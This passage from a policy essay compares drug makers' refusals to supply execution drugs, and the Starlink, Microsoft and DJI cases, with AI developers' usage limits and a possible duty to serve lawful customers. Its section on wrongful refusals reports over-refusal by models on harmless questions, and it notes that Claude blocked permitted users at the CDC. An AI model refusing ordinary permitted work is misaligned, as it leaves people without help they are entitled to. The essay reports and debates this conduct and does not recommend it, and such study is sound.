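These controls have the weaknesses of any contract, and they cannot restrict drugs a prison already has. Wiinberg predicted that Lundbeck's system would play "a substantial role" in restricting prisons' access but said the company could not make guarantees, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Pharmaceutical Company Restricts Access to Drug Used in U.S. Executions*.

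Some European suppliers went further and threatened to stop all sales to the US if their drugs were used in executions, according to The World (2014). In October 2013, Missouri was about to execute a man with propofol, the anesthetic that American hospitals use most. Nearly all of it came from the German-owned company Fresenius Kabi, and the European Union was considering export controls that could have left hospitals short. Governor Jay Nixon, who supported the death penalty, called off the execution and told the prison department to find another drug. Missouri resumed executions the next month with pentobarbital. The threat stopped Missouri from using propofol, but it worked because carrying it out would have hurt patients.

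### McKesson against Arkansas

In 2017 Arkansas scheduled eight executions in 11 days because its supply of midazolam, a sedative, was about to expire. The state's paralytic, vecuronium bromide, had come from the distributor McKesson. According to The Intercept's *Medical Director in Arkansas Could Lose License for Acquiring Execution Drug* (2017), McKesson alleged that the prison department had used its medical director's license to buy the drug. A deputy director of the department testified that he had ordered by phone and text message to avoid a paper trail, iNFOnews reported.

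Pfizer complained that McKesson had sold Arkansas the drug without Pfizer's knowledge. McKesson said the state had bought it on the understanding that it was for medical use, and offered a refund if the state returned it, according to Healthcare Packaging's *AK Execution Drugs May've Been Acquired Illegally*. The state kept the drug, and McKesson sued.

On April 19 Judge Alice Gray barred Arkansas from using the vecuronium bromide. *Pulaski County Judge Effectively Blocks All Executions* (Whites-Koditschek, 2017) reports that her order stopped all the scheduled executions, because prison officials said they could not get the drug anywhere else. Witnesses had disagreed about how frank the officials had been with McKesson. The state supreme court set the order aside, and Arkansas executed four men that month.

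McKesson and Arkansas kept arguing over whether the company could sue the state. The vecuronium bromide expired on March 1, 2018, and both sides asked the court to dismiss the case, according to KASU's *Arkansas, company seek to dismiss case over execution drug* (2018). The justices did so in April without deciding whether McKesson had been entitled to get its drug back.

### Alvogen against Nevada

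Nevada planned to execute Scott Dozier on July 11, 2018. Dozier had given up his appeals and asked to die, but Alvogen, which made the midazolam that Nevada intended to use, sued the day before the execution, and a judge halted it. In September, Judge Elizabeth Gonzalez ruled that the state had obtained the drug by "subterfuge," according to the Death Penalty Information Center.

Alvogen's contract with its distributor, Cardinal Health, forbade sales for executions, and two senior prison officials knew this when they bought the drug. The prison's pharmacy director had asked whether to order more, because she was certain that Alvogen would cut her off once the press found out. People who buy goods honestly can usually use them as they like, but Gonzalez found that Nevada had not bought the midazolam in good faith. She also accepted that companies' reputations would suffer if their medicines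 were used in executions.

Sandoz and Hikma, which made the other two drugs, had joined the suit and also opposed executions. Gonzalez denied them an order because they had not shown that they had sales controls in place with Cardinal Health when Nevada bought their products. Their objection to executions was not enough without a written restriction on the sale.

The ruling is encouraging for anyone who wants enforceable usage limits, because a judge enforced a private company's limit against a state that wanted to carry out a lawful sentence. But the state had also deceived the seller, so the case is weak evidence of how a court would treat a buyer that openly refuses to sign. After Dozier killed himself in prison, the Nevada Supreme Court's *Order Dismissing Appeals* (2019) ended the injunction in October 2019 because no execution was scheduled and the midazolam would expire within months.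 The next spring Nevada returned the expired drugs for a refund, and its attorney general acknowledged that the state had none left for an execution, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Drugmakers Drop Lawsuit as Nevada Returns Unused Execution Drugs* (2020).

### What the states did instead

Thirteen states passed secrecy laws between January 2011 and August 2018 that hid the new suppliers. The Death Penalty Information Center's *Behind the Curtain* (2018) reports that 17 states carried out 246 executions by lethal injection in that time, and that all 17 withheld at least some information about them. Officials argued that suppliers needed protection. Mark Brnovich, then Arizona's attorney general, accused activists of "seeking retaliation against companies lawfully supplying execution drugs," according to the Arizona Attorney General's Office. But secrecy also defeats distribution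 controls, because a manufacturer that cannot find out whose drug a prison used cannot tell which wholesaler broke its promise.

Many of the hidden suppliers were compounding pharmacies, which mix drugs to order and whose products do not go through federal approval. At least ten states had used them by 2017. According to The Christian Century, a Missouri corrections official testified that he took $11,000 in cash to a pharmacy he had found in the Yellow Pages. Texas changed its drugs in 2011 and moved to a single dose of pentobarbital in 2012 because of shortages. Scientific American's *Pfizer Ban on Lethal Drug Sales Complicates Executions in 20 States* reported that Pfizer's later restrictions made little difference to states that used a single drug. The restrictions mattered more to states that still needed several.

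A few states obtained drugs by misleading sellers or regulators. The Intercept found that in 2011 Texas used the federal drug registration of a hospital that had closed in 1983. In 2014 Louisiana bought 20 vials of a painkiller from a hospital that assumed they were for patients. The Food and Drug Administration blocked Texas and Arizona from importing thiopental from an Indian middleman, but in 2019 the Justice Department decided that the agency had no authority over drugs meant for executions. The Appeal's *U.S. Drug Companies Won't Help Execute People* reported that foreign purchases then became possible again.

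Other states turned to new methods or brought back old ones. In 2024 Alabama carried out the world's first execution with nitrogen gas, which kills by depriving the prisoner of oxygen. United Nations experts likened the method to torture, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Lethal Injection, Nitrogen, Firing Squads* (2026). Louisiana used it in March 2025 for its first execution in 15 years. South Carolina executed three prisoners by firing squad that year, and Idaho made the firing squad its main method in 2026. In April 2026 the Justice Department urged the federal prison system to return to pentobarbital and proposed adding the firing squad, electrocution and lethal gas, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *DPI's 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026).

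Most states that lost access to a lethal injection drug switched to another drug, and other execution methods are still exceptions. Of the 47 executions in 2025, 39 were by lethal injection, five by nitrogen and three by firing squad.

### Did executions fall?

The annual figures up to 2025 come from the Death Penalty Information Center's *Facts About the Death Penalty* (2026), and the 2026 figure from El Cronista's *US reaches 39 executions in 2026* (2026).

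| Year | Executions | Events |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 98 | The modern peak |
| 2009 | 52 | Hospira's manufacturing problems begin |
| 2011 | 43 | Hospira leaves the market and Lundbeck restricts pentobarbital |
| 2015 | 28 | Compounding pharmacies supply several states |
| 2021 | 11 | The lowest number since 1988, during the pandemic |
| 2024 | 25 | Utah, South Carolina and Indiana resume after more than a decade |
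| 2025 | 47 | Florida executes 19 people |
| 2026, to November | 39 | Florida executes 20 people |

Executions had fallen by almost half before the shortage began, so the refusals cannot account for the whole decline. The Marshall Project's *How the Drug Shortage Has Slowed the Death Penalty Treadmill* (2016) credits the shortage with helping the number drop further. If executions had kept falling after 2009 at the average rate of the previous ten years, about 6% a year, there would have been about 36 in 2015 and about 490 from 2010 through 2024. States and the federal government carried out 28 in 2015 and 419 over the whole period, which suggests that the shortage prevented or postponed roughly 70 executions. This rough estimate is fragile because it measures the earlier decline from the peak year and attributes every later change to the shortage. Juries were also passing fewer death sentences,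 and the pandemic interrupted executions.

The evidence of delay is clearer. Nevada has not executed anyone since 2006. Ohio said in 2015 that it was postponing all executions because it could not get the drugs. Tennessee halted executions in 2022 and announced in December 2024 that it was switching to pentobarbital alone, according to Law360's *Executions Rose In 2024 As Death Penalty Support Wanes* (2025). A ten-year delay matters a great deal to a prisoner, because a court or governor may change the sentence in the meantime.

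By 2025 the controls were not stopping states determined to execute people. Almost all of that year's increase in executions came from Florida. The Death Penalty Information Center (2025) counted 28 executions in ten states outside Florida, up from 25 in nine states in 2024. Florida's governor sets the execution dates, and the state used lethal injection throughout. In 2026 Florida broke its own record by November, while the other states carried out a total of 19 executions, nine of them in Texas.

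The refusals therefore delayed many executions and probably prevented some. They led states to change the drugs they used much more often than the method of execution. The refusals had less effect once the states had secret suppliers.

### Suffering under the substitutes

Boynton argues that opponents of the death penalty share the blame for increasingly inhumane executions, because they cut off the usual drugs and so pushed states toward worse ones. This is a serious objection to refusing on moral grounds, since a refusal can leave the victim worse off.

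Critics point first to three executions in 2014. Dennis McGuire gasped for many minutes in Ohio, Clayton Lockett took 43 minutes to die in Oklahoma, and Joseph Wood took nearly two hours in Arizona. The Week's *The free-market case for opposing the death penalty* attributes these deaths to experimental drug combinations that states adopted because of the shortage. All three states used midazolam, a sedative not normally given alone as an anesthetic for surgery.

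The drugs were not the only cause. Oklahoma's investigators blamed Lockett's death mainly on a badly placed intravenous line. Alabama first used nitrogen on Kenneth Smith, after staff had spent a night in 2022 failing to find a usable vein. In September 2026, Christa Pike survived two doses of pentobarbital in Tennessee. In November, Texas took 63 minutes to execute Reinaldo Dennes because staff had trouble finding his veins. Reprieve (2024), a group that campaigns against the death penalty, found that states had botched 8% of lethal injections of Black prisoners and 4% of those of white prisoners. Those rates cover the whole era of lethal injection, including the years when thiopental was available, so they do not show how much the substitutes increased botched executions.

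The companies could answer that a state that cannot execute someone humanely can choose not to execute them. That answer puts the main responsibility on the state, but it does not help a prisoner whose state executes them anyway. Some abolitionists reject the question itself. *Lethal Injection Then and Now* (Lain, 2026) quotes Henry Schwarzschild, who directed the American Civil Liberties Union's work against capital punishment, as writing that the worst sin is "to do well that which should not be done at all."

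An AI developer can give Schwarzschild's reply only about a use that it thinks nobody should carry out well. Anthropic might say this of mass surveillance, but not easily of autonomous weapons, which it opposed mainly because they would kill the wrong people. If its refusal led the Department to put a less accurate model in such a weapon, more of the wrong people could die, which would count against refusing by Anthropic's own reasoning.

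### Starlink, Microsoft and DJI

SpaceX turned on Starlink in Ukraine within days of the Russian invasion of February 2022, and Ukraine's army soon depended on it. The company could choose where the service worked, and in September 2022 Musk refused to extend it to Sevastopol. He cited the risk of complicity, and later said that US sanctions also barred service in Crimea without government approval. He said he would have switched it on if the US president had ordered him to. In February 2023, SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said the company had acted to limit Ukraine's use of Starlink to control drones because it had never meant the service to be a weapon.

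Ukraine had no comparable alternative to Starlink and kept using it. In June 2023 the Pentagon confirmed that it had a contract with SpaceX to provide the service to Ukraine. A government has more say over coverage under a paid contract than with a donated service, though the terms of this contract are not public.

Microsoft had much less information about what its customer, the Israeli military surveillance agency Unit 8200, was doing. In May 2025, three months before The Guardian's report on the recorded phone calls, Microsoft said it had found no evidence that anyone used its technology to harm people in Gaza, but that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers. After the report, it hired an outside law firm to investigate. On September 25, its president, Brad Smith, told staff about the cutoff and said the company had found evidence supporting parts of the reporting.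 He said Microsoft had relied on its own business records and had not read the customer's content.

According to The Guardian, Unit 8200 had moved the recordings out of Microsoft's data center within days of the first story and planned to use Amazon's cloud. An Israeli official said the army had lost no capability. The surveillance probably continued without Microsoft's help. Microsoft went on supplying the Israeli military with other services, including cybersecurity.

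For more than ten years, the Chinese company DJI, the largest maker of consumer drones, used software to keep its drones from taking off in or entering airspace around airports and other sensitive sites, though no US law required this. The software could not verify official permission, so police officers, firefighters and commercial pilots who had permission to fly sometimes had to ask DJI to unlock their drones. Some users modified the software to remove the limits.

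In January 2025 DJI replaced the enforced zones in the US with warnings that a pilot can dismiss. It explained that regulators hold the operator responsible. Congress was threatening to ban its new products at the time, but DJI denied that politics had played any part. Days before the change, a drone had hit and grounded a plane that was fighting wildfires in Los Angeles. Brendan Schulman, DJI's former policy chief, warned that the change could have a large effect on safety, especially among pilots who don't know the rules.

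### The cases beside Claude

The last column describes Anthropic's two red lines at the Department of War. The entries would be different for other AI arrangements, such as OpenAI's, which differs on detection.

| | Execution drugs | Starlink at Sevastopol | Microsoft and Unit 8200 | DJI's no-fly zones | Claude at the Department |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the refused use lawful? | Yes, where states allow it | Attacking warships is lawful in war, but sanctions may have barred the service | Disputed | Usually not without permission, but the software also blocked authorized flights | Partly, and its extent is disputed |
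| Can the seller detect it? | Rarely | Yes, from a terminal's location | Not from content, only from business records | Yes, from the drone's location | No, on classified networks |
| Can the seller cut off supply? | Future sales only | Immediately | Yes, for services in its cloud | It could block a flight | Future versions only |
| Are there substitutes? | Yes, often worse | Few in 2022 | Yes, other cloud companies | Other drones, or modified software | Yes, from OpenAI, Google and others |
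| Is the buyer a state? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly not | Yes |
| How did the buyer respond? | Deception, secrecy, other drugs and methods | Kept using the service | Moved the data | Asked for unlocking or altered the software | Labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk and replaced Claude |

The drug cases match Anthropic's position in most respects. A government wanted to do something legal, the seller refused for moral reasons, and the limit reached the government through intermediaries. Cardinal Health stood between Alvogen and the Nevada prisons much as Palantir stood between Anthropic and the officers who used Maven. Neither seller could see what the buyer did with the product once it arrived. Nevada knew about the limit and ignored it, which is a warning to any developer that relies on a contract alone. The Department at least openly demanded that Anthropic drop its limits, instead of agreeing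 to them and breaking them in secret.

The drug industry's experience partly shows what happens when every approved supplier refuses. States still executed 20 people in 2016 and 23 in 2017, because pentobarbital is an old chemical that a competent pharmacist can prepare. No comparably small supplier can build a frontier AI model, so a joint refusal by AI developers would probably work better than the drug makers' did, at least for uses that need the strongest models.

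Delay also does more harm in some cases than in others. When Nevada lost its midazolam, it had to postpone an execution, which is painful for a victim's family but does not endanger anyone. Ukraine's commanders lost the chance to attack a fleet that was firing missiles at their cities. Anthropic's limit on surveillance is closer to the Nevada case, while its limit on weapons could come closer to the Ukrainian one.

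The drug makers also had a simpler argument about purpose. Lundbeck could call an execution a misuse of Nembutal, its epilepsy drug, because nobody had developed it for killing people. Anthropic trained Claude Gov for national security customers and allowed it to help rank targets, so it could not call military use a misuse. It had to draw a line between similar military uses. Shotwell drew the same kind of line between giving Ukrainian soldiers an internet connection and letting them steer drones with it, and Ukraine's army had good reason to find that line artificial.

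An AI developer has more control than a drug maker over how its product behaves. Alvogen's midazolam will sedate anyone who receives a large enough dose, in a prison or a hospital, even if the company objects to its use in executions. An AI developer can train a model to decline a request, as DJI programmed its drones to stay out of certain airspace. This gives the developer a way to resist a customer who breaks a promise, but it can also block people who have permission, as happened with DJI's drones and with Claude at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

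A developer's power to alter its model gives the customer a reason for distrust that prisons never had. A drug maker that weakened its drug to sabotage executions would also harm hospital patients, who get the same vials. Claude Gov is a separate set of models for government, so a fault in it would not show up among Anthropic's ordinary customers. An agreement that the developer will not add undisclosed refusals could reduce the Department's worry about a secretly altered update. But a contractual red line does not by itself change the model, so in that respect Anthropic's clause was more like Alvogen's than like DJI's software.

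The buyers also had different amounts of power over the sellers. No state is known to have responded to Pfizer's refusal by barring the company from its public hospitals, which would have deprived the state's own patients of Pfizer's other medicines. States had to hide their purchases from the drug makers or find another supplier. The Department could find another supplier and also threaten Anthropic's sales to other military contractors, so refusing was riskier for Anthropic than for Pfizer.

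## Private customers and the duty to serve

Unlike the Department of War, which could punish a supplier that refused it, most customers can only complain or leave. A licensed firearms dealer who wants bookkeeping help cannot put pressure on OpenAI, and neither can a novelist whose scenes a model will not write. The main argument on their behalf is that developers have a duty to serve, meaning an obligation to supply all lawful customers on equal terms.

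The argument for a duty to serve is that customers may come to depend on a few AI companies. A gun dealer can keep books without a chatbot today. But suppose that in ten years accounting programs, bank help lines and tax software all run on models from three companies, and all three exclude the gun trade. The dealer could then hardly run a shop, despite having broken no law. Supporters of the duty conclude that when a service becomes necessary and only a few companies supply it, those companies should not choose which lawful people may use it, because freedom of contract is fair only to customers who can find another seller.

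### Carriers, utilities and bottlenecks

The law already imposes a duty to serve on some businesses. Centuries ago, English judges required innkeepers, ferrymen and carriers of goods to serve anyone who could pay. A traveler turned away at night on an empty road had nowhere else to go. American law later applied the same rule to railroads and telephone companies, which it calls common carriers. The duty usually applies when a company offers its service to the general public. A carrier may still refuse customers who won't pay, and it may set reasonable rules as long as they apply to everyone.

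Public utilities have a broader duty to serve than ordinary businesses. A government typically gives an electric company the sole right to serve a district and approves its prices. In return, the company must connect the households there, including some that cost more to reach than they will ever pay. The duty arises when a company has a monopoly over something people need, often because a second set of wires would be wasteful.

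A business can face this kind of regulation without being a monopoly. In *Munn v. Illinois* (1877), the Supreme Court let Illinois cap the prices that grain warehouses in Chicago charged. Nine firms controlled the city's fourteen grain elevators and agreed on prices every year, and nearly all the grain from several states passed through those elevators.

Competition law has a narrower rule, the essential facilities doctrine, which protects rivals. In 1912 the Supreme Court ordered a group of railroads that controlled the rail crossings at St. Louis to admit other railroads on reasonable terms. In a later case between the telephone companies MCI and AT&T, a federal appeals court set out four conditions: a monopolist controls the facility, a competitor can't duplicate it at reasonable cost, the monopolist has refused access, and providing access is feasible. The doctrine is a weak foundation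 for new claims, because the Supreme Court said in 2004 that it had never recognized the doctrine.

| Duty | What triggers it | How frontier models fit now |
|---|---|---|
| Common carriage | Offering a service to the public at large | Partly, since almost anyone can open an account, but developers publish exclusions |
| Public utility | A monopoly over something people need | Poorly, since several developers compete |
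| Essential facility | A monopolist shuts a rival out of something it cannot duplicate | Poorly, while others sell comparable models |

A usage policy that lists the uses a developer rejects is not enough to show that the developer never offered to serve everyone. If it were, a railroad could have escaped its duty to serve by announcing which passengers it did not want to carry.

Developers have a better objection, which is that a model writes its answers, whereas a telephone company only carries calls. Requiring a developer to write every lawful text is more like requiring a ghostwriter to accept every client. The objection is weaker for routine work such as sorting invoices, where the customer isn't asking for the developer's views.

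### What the terms forbid

Davidson, Burnat and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, compared the terms that five developers had published by November 2025 and sorted the prohibitions into 15 categories. Anthropic's terms covered all 15, OpenAI's 13, Google's 10, DeepSeek's 8 and xAI's 7. Only four categories appeared in all five: illegal activity, incitement to violence or hatred, child safety and abuse of the platform. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had a category on designing weapons, or one on surveillance and criminal justice.

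These counts are a poor measure of strictness. The researchers began with Anthropic's terms, which helps explain its full score, and a category counts the same whether it contains one vague clause or twenty precise ones. The terms also don't show what a developer enforces. xAI prohibited content that endangers children, yet Davidson and colleagues cite reports that users of its Grok model generated at least 20,000 sexualized images of women and children in the weeks after December 25, 2025.

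An earlier and broader survey, Kevin Klyman's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024), found 127 distinct restrictions in the policies of 30 developers. Klyman observed that developers alone decide what use is acceptable and rarely disclose how they enforce the rules.

The safety argument is that a developer should block uses that would cause serious harm. It supports some of these restrictions much better than others, though people often use it to defend all of them.

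| What the limit protects | Examples | Does the safety argument cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Other people | Bans on fraud, hacking and designing weapons | Yes |
| The user | Bans on content that encourages self-harm, or on medical advice without a professional | Yes for children, less clearly for adults |
| The developer's reputation | Bans on sexual fiction for adults | No |
| The developer's market | Bans on training a rival model on the output | Only if the copy would be dangerous |

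Many clauses serve several purposes. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI all set conditions on high-stakes uses, such as decisions about housing or jobs, and Anthropic and OpenAI require a person to review those decisions. These rules protect applicants from bad decisions and developers from lawsuits.

It can be hard to tell whether a medical clause is a warning or legal cover. OpenAI's terms said its services were "not intended for use in the diagnosis or treatment of any health condition." In January 2026 it launched ChatGPT Health and reported that over 230 million people a week were asking ChatGPT about health and wellness. Anthropic, which classed healthcare as high-risk, announced Claude for Healthcare the same month. A patient who reads such a clause cannot tell how dangerous the developer thinks the use is, although a developer can reasonably say that a product built for clinics is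 safer than a general chatbot.

Refusing to write sexual fiction is more clearly a business choice. Anthropic, DeepSeek and Google prohibited explicit content, while Davidson and colleagues recorded no such prohibition for OpenAI or xAI. A developer can claim the same freedom as a bookshop that declines to stock erotica, but it should not call the choice a safety measure unless the content involves children or real people who have not consented.

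Developers also forbid customers from using a model's output to train competing models, a practice called distillation. The copy may keep the original's abilities but lose its trained refusals, which is a safety problem if those abilities include building malware. If a rival copies only the ability to summarize contracts, the main loss is the developer's revenue.

### Refused because of the owner

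Some limits depend on who the customer is rather than how they use the model. Anthropic already barred customers in China and some other countries. In September 2025 it extended the ban to companies more than 50% owned by companies from those places, "regardless of where they operate," RTÉ reported. Anthropic argued in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) that such owners can face legal demands to share data or cooperate with intelligence services.

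Suppose a Chinese parent owns 51% of one Singapore company and 49% of another, and both want Claude for payroll. Anthropic's rule excludes only the first, although neither has done anything suspicious. Anthropic can reply that ownership is easier to check than a customer's intentions, and that a harmless subsidiary may still have to hand over what it builds. Both points are reasonable, and every ownership test needs a cutoff. Critics can reply that the rule also serves Anthropic's politics. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025) noted that Amodei had publicly called for technological sanctions on China.

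The ban matters to the argument about a duty to serve because it applies even to customers who break no law. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban*, citing the Financial Times, reports that Ant Financial and ByteDance got access through overseas subsidiaries and cloud services such as Microsoft Azure. They reportedly broke Anthropic's terms but no American or Chinese law.

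Enforcing the ban also affected other users. The Decoder's *Claude Code's complicated China problem involves bans on both sides* describes reports of hidden code in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, that could flag users based in China or linked to a Chinese laboratory. An Anthropic employee said the code was an experiment to prevent account abuse and distillation, and that stronger safeguards had since replaced it. Alibaba banned its staff from using Claude Code.

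OpenAI's dispute over Cursor, a popular program for writing software with AI, also began with a change of owner. SpaceX, which had already absorbed Musk's xAI, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on August 14, 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it would stop supplying its models to Cursor on November 12 and provide no new ones before then. The contract gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of control.

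OpenAI wrote that it "cannot be confident" SpaceX would respect its terms, citing Twitter's breach of a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought it and Musk's admission under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms. The admission concerned distillation, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026). Both examples were commercial disputes. OpenAI also gave a reason closer to safety, its responsibility for Astra, its most capable model.

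The programmers who used Cursor had not broken any terms. They could still enter their own OpenAI account key and pay OpenAI directly, but the key would not work for autocomplete or background agents, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026). They could also switch to Claude or another model inside the program. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, said OpenAI served only about 5% of Cursor's customers. The essential facilities doctrine therefore fits the case poorly, even though SpaceX competes with OpenAI.

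OpenAI did not go through with the cutoff. On November 12 it extended access without naming a new cutoff date, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On December 2 the company announced a new agreement that keeps its models, including Astra, in the program, which SpaceX had just renamed Grok Build. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*, reports that the deal includes stronger protections on how customers use the models and their output.

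OpenAI has not described those protections, so outsiders cannot tell whether they resolved its concern. Clubic repeats TechCrunch's guesses that OpenAI wanted the revenue before its stock market listing and that SpaceX hoped to rent data centers to OpenAI, and notes that nothing confirms them. Bargaining protected Cursor's users without any legal duty, but they had a $60 billion company negotiating for them, which a programmer with a closed account does not have.

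### Wrongful refusals and closed accounts

Some lawful customers lose access by mistake. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2024) asked several models 250 harmless but alarming-sounding questions, such as how to kill (stop) a Python process. Meta's Llama 2 refused more than a third of them. That model is now old, and developers have improved. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) reported that new filters against weapons questions raised refusals in ordinary use by 0.38 percentage points, a difference that chance could explain. If the difference was real, the filters would block 3,800 more requests in every million, rightly or wrongly.

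Researchers face a different problem, because they often study what the terms prohibit. Davidson and colleagues found that people working on security, psychology and computational social science must guess whether a clause covers their work. OpenAI's terms, for example, prohibit using someone's personal traits to predict whether they will commit a crime. A criminologist testing the model for bias in such predictions would have to ask it to make them.

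Reports of wrongly closed accounts are harder to assess. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026) describes users who said they lost their accounts after verifying their identity with a Chinese passport, and others who said they could still use Claude. Anthropic's rule concerns location and ownership, so a Chinese citizen living in Toronto should be eligible. If Anthropic closed any account because of a passport alone, it went beyond its written rule. But the reports are unverified, and some of these users may have been in China.

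Anthropic and OpenAI both let banned users appeal, but each company decides its own appeals. A Google case that The New York Times reported in 2022 shows the weakness of this. A father had photographed his young son's infection for a doctor, and Google's software flagged the pictures as child abuse. Police investigated and cleared him, but Google still refused to restore his account, which held years of email and family photos.

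Utility customers are better protected than AI customers. State commissions commonly require utilities to give notice before disconnecting a household, and they hear customers' complaints. A telephone company generally needs federal permission to discontinue a service. OpenAI can retire a model when it chooses, and plans to drop GPT-5.6 from ChatGPT on December 23. TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model’s demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date* (2026) quotes one anonymous user who called it "the only model usable for cybersecurity research." One online complaint is weak evidence of a wider problem, and keeping every old model running would use computing capacity that other customers need.

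A government could require developers to provide notice, reasons and an outside appeal without requiring them to accept every lawful customer. Such a rule would have helped the father in the Google case. It would not help the firearms dealer, because a developer that openly excludes the gun trade is not making a mistake when it refuses a dealer.

### Several competitors

Developers' simplest reply is that customers can go elsewhere. Davidson and colleagues' comparison partly supports this, since when one developer refuses a customer, another often has no rule on the subject. Cursor had other models ready before OpenAI gave notice.

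The reply is weaker if developers all exclude the same uses. *Munn* involved nine firms, about as many as supply the leading AI models, but having nine to choose from did not protect farmers because they all charged the same prices. AI developers could end up excluding the same uses without any agreement, because they fear the same bad publicity and lawsuits. So the number of developers matters less than whether at least one good one will take the customer. At present one usually will if the use is lawful, which is a strong reason not to impose the duty now. That could change if the market shrinks to two or three companies.

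### What open-weight licenses restrict

A customer can also run an open-weight model instead of using a hosted service. Grogan's argument that this frees governments from their vendors applies to companies and novelists too. Running an open model takes money and skill, and the best open models trail the best closed ones. Some developers also set rules for how their open-weight models may be used.

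Developers can restrict how their models are used in two main ways. They can write their own license and make the restrictions a condition of using the model. Meta's Llama license bans certain uses and requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission, a clause aimed at large competitors. Or they can release the model under a standard open-source license and publish a separate usage policy. Google did something similar with Gemma, but under its own terms instead of a standard license.

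*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. Only 21.2% had a usage policy that was mentioned in the license or on the model's description page. That share does not count Alibaba's Qwen models, about a fifth of the sample, because Alibaba published a policy for them but did not mention it in either place. Counting them would raise the share to about 40%. Permissive licenses, which let anyone use, change and share a model for almost any purpose, covered 61.4% of the sample.

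Chae and colleagues give four reasons why such policies are hard to enforce, and one example can illustrate them all. Suppose a developer releases a model under the permissive Apache license and posts a policy on its website that forbids tracking people without consent. A small company retrains the model and uploads its own version, which a private investigator downloads and uses to follow people's movements.

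The investigator never agreed to the policy and probably never saw it, since the new version's page doesn't have to mention it. American courts have been skeptical of terms that a website merely links to. The Apache license, which did come with the model, grants broad rights without conditions on use, so a court could find that it overrides the policy. As with any downloaded model, the developer will probably never find out how the investigator uses it.

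Custom licenses avoid some of these problems but may not bind everyone who uses the model. An open-source license relies on copyright. Chae and colleagues point out that copyright requires a human author, so the numbers that make up a trained model may not qualify, although no court has settled this. If they don't, the developer would have to rely on contract, which binds only people who accepted its terms.

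This weakness helps customers whom developers refuse, but it also undermines the safety argument for refusing them. If a free model can do the job, the refusal barely affects the customer and protects nobody. Otherwise, the refusal may prevent harm, but it also leaves the customer without an alternative. Which case applies depends on the use. A small model can write erotica, but finding new flaws in a bank's software takes a much better one, and developers also have the best reason to be careful with that use.

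### Lawful uses that do harm

The most serious objection to a duty to serve every lawful customer is that it would make developers help with lawful cruelty. The standard for everyone would become "all lawful uses", and the law has gaps, like the one around purchased data. Those gaps may leave room for a private investigator working for a stalker, a company that floods a town meeting with invented letters, or a seller of fake product testimonials.

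Railroads have faced a similar dispute over the duty to serve. In 2009 Union Pacific asked federal regulators to excuse it from hauling chlorine from Utah to Texas and Louisiana. A leak could kill people along the route, and the buyers had closer suppliers. The Surface Transportation Board refused because the shipments were lawful and fell under the railroad's duty as a common carrier.

Supporters of the duty can answer that the board, unlike the railroad, was a public body that had to give reasons for its decision, which a court could review. They can also point out that the duty allows exceptions. It never required an innkeeper to admit a guest who was starting fights, and a regulator could let developers refuse uses that endanger other people. But someone would then have to decide which lawful uses are dangerous enough to refuse, and a regulator might decide more slowly or less well than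 a developer.

Banks have faced a similar demand. In January 2021 the regulator of American national banks issued a rule that would have required the largest banks to judge customers individually rather than refuse whole lawful industries, such as gun makers. The regulator shelved the rule two weeks later, after a new president took office. A similar rule for AI developers would let them turn away a firearms dealer for committing fraud but not for selling guns.

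A more modest duty would require equal treatment and leave the list of forbidden uses to the developer. US law already forbids refusing a contract because of someone's race. A wider rule might let Anthropic ban covert surveillance if the ban covered every private customer, but require a specific reason for refusing a customer because of who they are. OpenAI could probably have met that standard by citing xAI's admitted breach of OpenAI's terms. Anthropic would find it harder to justify refusing the payroll company in Singapore, because its only evidence would be the name of the majority shareholder. It would have to persuade a regulator that Chinese ownership is itself the risk, and if the regulator agreed, the government could write the ban into its export rules.

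## Refusing to buy, blacklisting and compelling supply in US law

AI developers have no legal duty to serve, so Anthropic could legally reject the Department of War's terms. The government could then buy from another company, exclude Anthropic from government work, or order it to deliver. Under US law, buying from another company is easy. The law also allows the government to exclude a company, though two federal courts have disagreed about the conditions, and to compel supply under a statute that no court has applied to an AI model.

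### Buying from someone else

The Department needs little justification to stop buying a product. Federal contracts generally let the government end them for its own convenience, and in *Perkins v. Lukens Steel* (1940) the Supreme Court held that the government may choose its suppliers much as a private buyer does. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, who heard Anthropic's main lawsuit, never questioned this. Her preliminary order in March did not require the Department to use Claude or prevent it from switching to another supplier. Her final ruling in August also left the government free to end its contracts with Anthropic by lawful means.

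The main exception concerns speech. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), a Kansas trash hauler said he had lost a county contract because he criticized the commissioners, and the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects contractors from that kind of punishment. Lin asked the government's lawyer whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the President would be unconstitutional, and the lawyer was "reticent to offer" a yes or no.

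The Department could not have solved its whole problem by ending its own contract, because it also used other companies' products that contained Claude. Lin thought ordinary procurement rules could handle this. An agency can debar a company, for example, which generally stops contractors from giving it subcontracts worth more than $45,000. But debarment requires notice and a chance to respond and usually lasts no more than three years, whereas Hegseth wanted something faster and permanent.

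### Two statutes on exclusion

On March 3, Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes. Lawfare explained that Anthropic filed two lawsuits on March 9 because the Department had relied on both statutes. Challenges under the newer one go directly to the D.C. Circuit appeals court.

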